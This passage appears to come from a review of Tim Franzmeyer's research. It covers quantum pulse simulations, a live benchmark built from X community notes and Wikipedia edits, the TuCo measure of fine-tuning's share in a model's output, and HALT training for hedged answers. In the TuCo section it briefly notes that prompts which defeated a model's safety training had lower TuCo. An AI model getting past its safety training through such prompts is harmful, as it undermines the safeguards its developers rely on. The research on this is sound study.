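These are very good numbers, and people often quote 0.999 as the threshold for quantum computing with error correction. But the transmon figure assumes a qubit that keeps its state for 500 microseconds, about the best that laboratories have achieved. If the qubit keeps its state for only 48 microseconds, as in an earlier IBM experiment, the simulated fidelity of the new pulse drops to 0.997.

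That IBM experiment also gives an idea of how much a simulation can differ from a device. IBM's reset pulse had a fidelity of 0.996 in an ideal simulation and 0.983 on the hardware, so the real error was about four times as large. Ernst and colleagues suggest that the limits of the electronics could explain the gap, but when they simulated a standard pulse with those limits included, the fidelity was 0.992. That accounts for less than half of the measured error, so something else on the device must have caused the rest.

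A simulation of this kind can compare methods under identical conditions and rule out pulses that fail even when every source of error is known, but it cannot show how a pulse performs under disturbances that nobody has modelled. Simulations can also produce ideas worth testing. For example, the transmon agent repeatedly found a pulse with a small, sudden frequency shift near the end, which corrects a disturbance caused by the pulse itself. The researchers reduced this pulse to a simple shape with four adjustable numbers, so a laboratory could tune it by hand.

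When the paper appeared, the researchers were still checking their pulses on physical devices. *From Classical to Quantum Reinforcement Learning and Its Applications in Quantum Control* (2026), a beginner's tutorial, cites the paper, but the citation doesn't show whether the pulses work on hardware. Another option is to train the agent on a device from the start. The researchers estimate that learning the transmon reset this way would take about 148,000 measurements, and an earlier experiment on a superconducting computer made around a million measurements per operation within hours.

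## Studies of language models: live human judgements and the effects of fine-tuning

Franzmeyer's first paper on language models, *HelloFresh* (Franzmeyer, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2024), is based on records of what people did, like the work on imitation. It tested models on two decisions that volunteers make every day: whether a note on a social-media post is helpful, and whether an edit to Wikipedia should stand.

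### Testing models on new notes and edits

Most benchmarks are fixed sets of questions. Once the questions are online, they can end up in the training data of new models, sometimes translated or paraphrased, and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. A note or edit written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. Later models may train on it, however, so the test needs a constant supply of new notes and edits.

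On X, formerly Twitter, people who sign up as contributors can add a note to a misleading post. Other contributors vote on the note, and X shows it publicly if enough people with differing voting records find it helpful. The benchmark uses X's verdict, helpful or not helpful, as the correct answer.

Wikipedia does not formally accept or reject edits, so the researchers inferred the outcome from each article's later history. They counted an edit as accepted if the paragraph then stayed unchanged through at least N further edits to the article, and as rejected if someone reversed it and the paragraph stayed unchanged after that. They discarded all other edits. The threshold is N = 2 + L/10, where L is the number of paragraphs in the article, so a paragraph in a 40-paragraph article has to stay unchanged through six later edits.

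The test sets contained about 3,000 notes from October 2023 to January 2024 and about 4,000 edits from February and March 2024, with equal numbers of good and bad items. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B. (The "70B" in the last name means 70 billion parameters, the adjustable values in the network.) According to the paper, the first three models were used on 11–15 February 2024, before most of the edits existed, so at least one of its dates must be wrong.

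Each model answered both directly and after composing a web search and reading summaries of up to five pages. The researchers removed X and Wikipedia from the search results so that a model could not look up the outcome. They also tried five wordings of each question, because the wording greatly affected the results.

The main score was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of model-approved items that people also approved, and recall is the share of human-approved items that the model also approved.

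F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 consistently ranked first on the notes and GPT-3.5 on the edits, where GPT-4 scored below 20% without web search. The rankings changed little between periods. A benchmark with changing questions needs this stability for people to compare models over time.

In a simulated deployment, the researchers considered only models with a recall of at least 20%, chose the most precise model and wording on the first half of the data, and tested them on the second half. GPT-4 reached 75% precision on notes and GPT-3.5 reached 90% on edits. Approving everything would have given 50%, because half the items were good. On Wikipedia itself, approving every edit would be right about 96% of the time, because people reversed only about 300,000 of some seven million edits in January 2024. The hard part of reviewing real edits is finding the few bad ones,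 and high precision in approving good edits is weak evidence that a model can do that.

Web search usually helped with the notes, but on the edits it lowered GPT-3.5's F1 by 7.3% and Mixtral's by 8.9%. When the researchers replaced the web summaries with text on unrelated topics, the scores on the edits fell by 22.2% for GPT-3.5 and 4.3% for Mixtral. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the quantity of text confused the models. This fits GPT-3.5's results, but Mixtral lost more from relevant summaries than from irrelevant text, so quantity can't fully explain its drop.

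These scores are now out of date, because much stronger models have replaced the five tested. The researchers planned to publish new items every quarter, score submitted predictions, and only then release the answers. Franzmeyer's home page lists the paper's acceptance but no later release, and it is unclear whether the updates continued. If they stopped, the benchmark has lost its main advantage, since newer models may have trained on its items.

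### Volunteers' decisions as a standard of truth

Franzmeyer and colleagues call both tasks subjective and describe the score as agreement with the volunteers' consensus. A model with a perfect score would therefore also reproduce the volunteers' mistakes.

X's rule makes it harder for one like-minded group to get a note approved. But of roughly 100,000 notes proposed in January 2024, only about 11,000 got a verdict either way, so the test covers the cases that were easiest to settle or attracted the most attention. It also leaves out posts with images or video, which receive more than half of all notes. And a note can be accurate but unhelpful, for example if it is irrelevant.

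Every model did worse on notes with only 5 to 36 votes, where F1 was about 30% lower. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that X's algorithm is unreliable when few people vote. Alternatively, these posts may be about obscure subjects that models know less about. Experts could determine which explanation is right by checking a sample of notes with few votes, but the paper includes no such check.

A sentence's survival on Wikipedia is weaker evidence than a vote. An error may survive because nobody has looked at it, and an editor may remove a true sentence because it lacks a source. The labelling rule reduces the first problem somewhat by requiring several later edits within a short time, which favours busy articles, where someone is more likely to notice a mistake. Wrong labels affect every model's score, so the models' ranking is more trustworthy than their percentage scores.

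### How much of an answer comes from fine-tuning

*TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) measures the effect of fine-tuning for one prompt at a time, whereas researchers usually judge it from average scores over many questions. The method compares two models on the same input, much as Nuti and Franzmeyer had earlier compared two diffusion models to extract a reward.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds its own output to that list. The final hidden state determines what the model writes next. Nuti and colleagues run the fine-tuned model and, at each layer, also feed the current hidden state into the matching layer of the original model. This splits the fine-tuned layer's output into two parts:

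- **The pre-training component (PTC)** is what the original layer would have added.
- **The fine-tuning component (FTC)** is the fine-tuned layer's output minus the original layer's output.

The researchers add up each component over all the layers, using only the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to start its answer. The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, is fine-tuning's share:

TuCo = ‖ΣFTC‖ / (‖ΣPTC‖ + ‖ΣFTC‖)

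The bars denote size, here the sum of the absolute values in the list. In an example adapted from the paper, a model has four layers and its hidden state is a single number.

| Layer | Pre-training component | Fine-tuning component |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 2 |

TuCo is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5. The researchers considered using the largest share that fine-tuning reaches at any layer, but in this example that would be 100%, because pre-training adds nothing until the third layer.

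The split is exact, but which effects it attributes to pre-training and which to fine-tuning is partly a convention. If fine-tuning changes the first layer, the original second layer receives an altered input, and its whole response to that input counts as pre-training. Contributions can also cancel out. If fine-tuning added 4 in one layer and −4 in a later one, its total would be zero, even if the 4 had affected the layers in between.

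Nuti and colleagues also proved that if fine-tuning's share stays small at every layer, the two models must end in similar states:

difference between final states ≤ L × M × (1 + K)^L × β/(1 − β)

L is the number of layers and β is the largest share at any layer. M is the largest output an original layer can produce, and K measures how sharply that output can change with the input. The limit is very loose, since (1 + K)^L exceeds four billion when K = 1 and L = 32. It also applies to the largest share, whereas TuCo uses the share after the last layer. The case for TuCo therefore depends on the experiments.

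In the first experiment, the researchers multiplied the fine-tuning component by a factor between 0.75 and 1.25 at every layer. They asked nine models yes-or-no questions about views and personality traits, using some of the questions to choose the factor and the rest to test it. Average agreement with a view or trait rose by 1.55% to 5.18%, depending on the model, when they chose the factor to raise agreement, and fell by 2.80% to 25.24% when they chose it to lower agreement. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, improved significantly in 71% of the subjects.

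The size of the fine-tuning component affects what a model answers. For example, increasing it by 25% raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. Nuti and colleagues conclude that such beliefs are strongly represented in the fine-tuning data, but they didn't examine it.

A second experiment compared chats, which resemble fine-tuning data, with extracts from web pages, which resemble the original training data. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen chat had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen extract at least 89% of the time. For the ninth, Zephyr Gemma, it was 63%. Chats differ from web pages in layout as well as content, so it isn't clear which raises TuCo. TuCo also tended to be lower for prompts that defeated a model's safety training, which fits the idea that such prompts weaken the effect of fine-tuning.

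A simpler measure would compare only the final states of the two models. To show the difference, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a growing list of questions such as "Could you tell me if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris?", each answered "No", followed by a question about rain. As the list grew, TuCo at first rose while the simpler measure fell. The researchers interpret the rise as growing activity in the parts of the model that produce refusals. But "No" could also be a wrong answer about the Eiffel Tower, so the model may not have treated the examples as refusals.

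TuCo takes about as much computing as running the model twice, and it requires both the original and the fine-tuned version. Developers have both, and so do users of open models such as Llama 3. Outsiders cannot apply it to a model they can reach only through a company's service. The largest model in the experiments had 13 billion parameters.

### Training a model to stop when it is unsure

Fine-tuning can make a model less truthful. If the training answers contain facts the model never learned, it may learn to answer confidently whether or not it is right. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2025), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, tried to prevent this by training each model only on statements it could already get right. The work came from Franzmeyer's Meta internship, and ICLR published the paper in 2026. HALT and TuCo are the latest entries in the bibliography *Tim Franzmeyer*,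 which ends in June 2025.

The method edits the training answers in four steps:

1. The original model answers each training question, with four worked examples in the prompt to show it the format.
2. A program or another language model cuts the answer into fragments. These are single facts in a biography, steps in a mathematical solution, sentences in a medical answer and lines in a piece of code.
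3. A larger model, Llama 3 405B, checks the fragments against a reference, such as a Wikipedia article or a worked solution.
4. In biographies, the researchers delete the wrong facts. In the other subjects each step may depend on the one before, so they cut everything from the first error onwards and write "Unsure from here".

They then fine-tune the original model on the edited answers. The check counts anything the model got right as knowledge, even a lucky guess. To control how cautious the final model is, the researchers sample five answers to each question and edit a better or a worse one. For Saint Daniel the Stylite, the most cautious training answer contains only his date of death. The least cautious also includes his approximate year of birth, his feast day and the fact that he was a Christian saint.

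Franzmeyer and colleagues tested Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3 on biographies, competition mathematics, medical questions and introductory programming problems. Correctness is the share of an answer's fragments that are correct. Completeness is the number of correct fragments divided by the number that a full answer needs. HALT raised correctness by 15% on average.

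They trained one Llama 3 70B model on all four subjects with the most cautious setting. Its correctness was 87%, up from 51% with standard fine-tuning, but its average completeness was 25%. According to the abstract, that is 53% of the completeness standard fine-tuning achieved, which would put the standard model at about 47%.

Suppose full answers to a set of questions need 100 fragments. On these averages, the standard model would produce about 47 correct fragments and 45 wrong ones, while HALT would produce about 25 correct and 4 wrong. With HALT, the user loses about 22 correct fragments but avoids about 41 wrong ones. That is a good trade-off for medical advice, but a poorer one for a programmer who can run the code to check it.

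How HALT compares with other training methods depends on what counts as complete. HALT had the highest F1 outright in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and subject when the standard was a full answer, and it had the highest in 13 when the standard was what the original model could get right. The second standard favours HALT because it is close to what HALT trains a model to produce.

The results also depend on Llama 3 405B's marking. The researchers checked 300 answers per subject by hand and found that Llama had misjudged about 3% of the facts in biographies but about one in seven lines of code, so the coding results are the least certain.

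Franzmeyer and colleagues also report that HALT does little harm to a model's general ability to follow instructions. A separate language model compared HALT's answers with those of the base Llama 3 70B and preferred HALT's in 50.8% of the comparisons that were not ties. But all 578 prompts came from the four subjects the researchers had trained the models on, so this is a weak test of general ability. HALT won 66% of the comparisons on biographies and fewer than half in each of the other subjects.

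In a variant of HALT, the model marks the doubtful part of an answer as uncertain instead of cutting it. For Llama 3 70B, the unmarked parts were about as accurate as ordinary HALT answers, and the whole answers were about as complete as those from standard fine-tuning. This design seems better for code or mathematics, since the reader can check the doubtful steps. The researchers did not try it on biographies, where a model could add uncertain facts indefinitely.

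### Other ways to make a model hold back

Earlier methods often taught a model either to answer a question in full or to decline it. Franzmeyer and colleagues compared HALT with one of these, called IDK. On programming problems with Llama 3 8B, F1 measured against a full answer was 0.05 for IDK and 0.35 for HALT. Partial answers help on such tasks because a model that can't finish a program may still get the first lines right. The coding assistant that Ellis and colleagues built also stops partway, but at points where the programmer has a decision to make rather than where its own code may be wrong.

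*Leveraging Data to Say No*, also published at ICLR in 2026, presents a training-free method for models that work with both images and text. A separate model scores how well an answer matches the image, and a stored collection of images and text makes the scores more reliable. Developers can add this method to an existing model, whereas HALT requires new training data for each model but no extra computation when the model answers.

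*Select2Plan*, by Buoso, Robinson and colleagues (2024), whom Franzmeyer co-supervised, also used stored examples instead of fine-tuning, to help Gemini 1.5 Pro plan a robot's route from camera images. With ten examples from the same camera in the prompt, the routes scored 270.70 out of 300 for agreement with an expert's, compared with 147.82 without examples.
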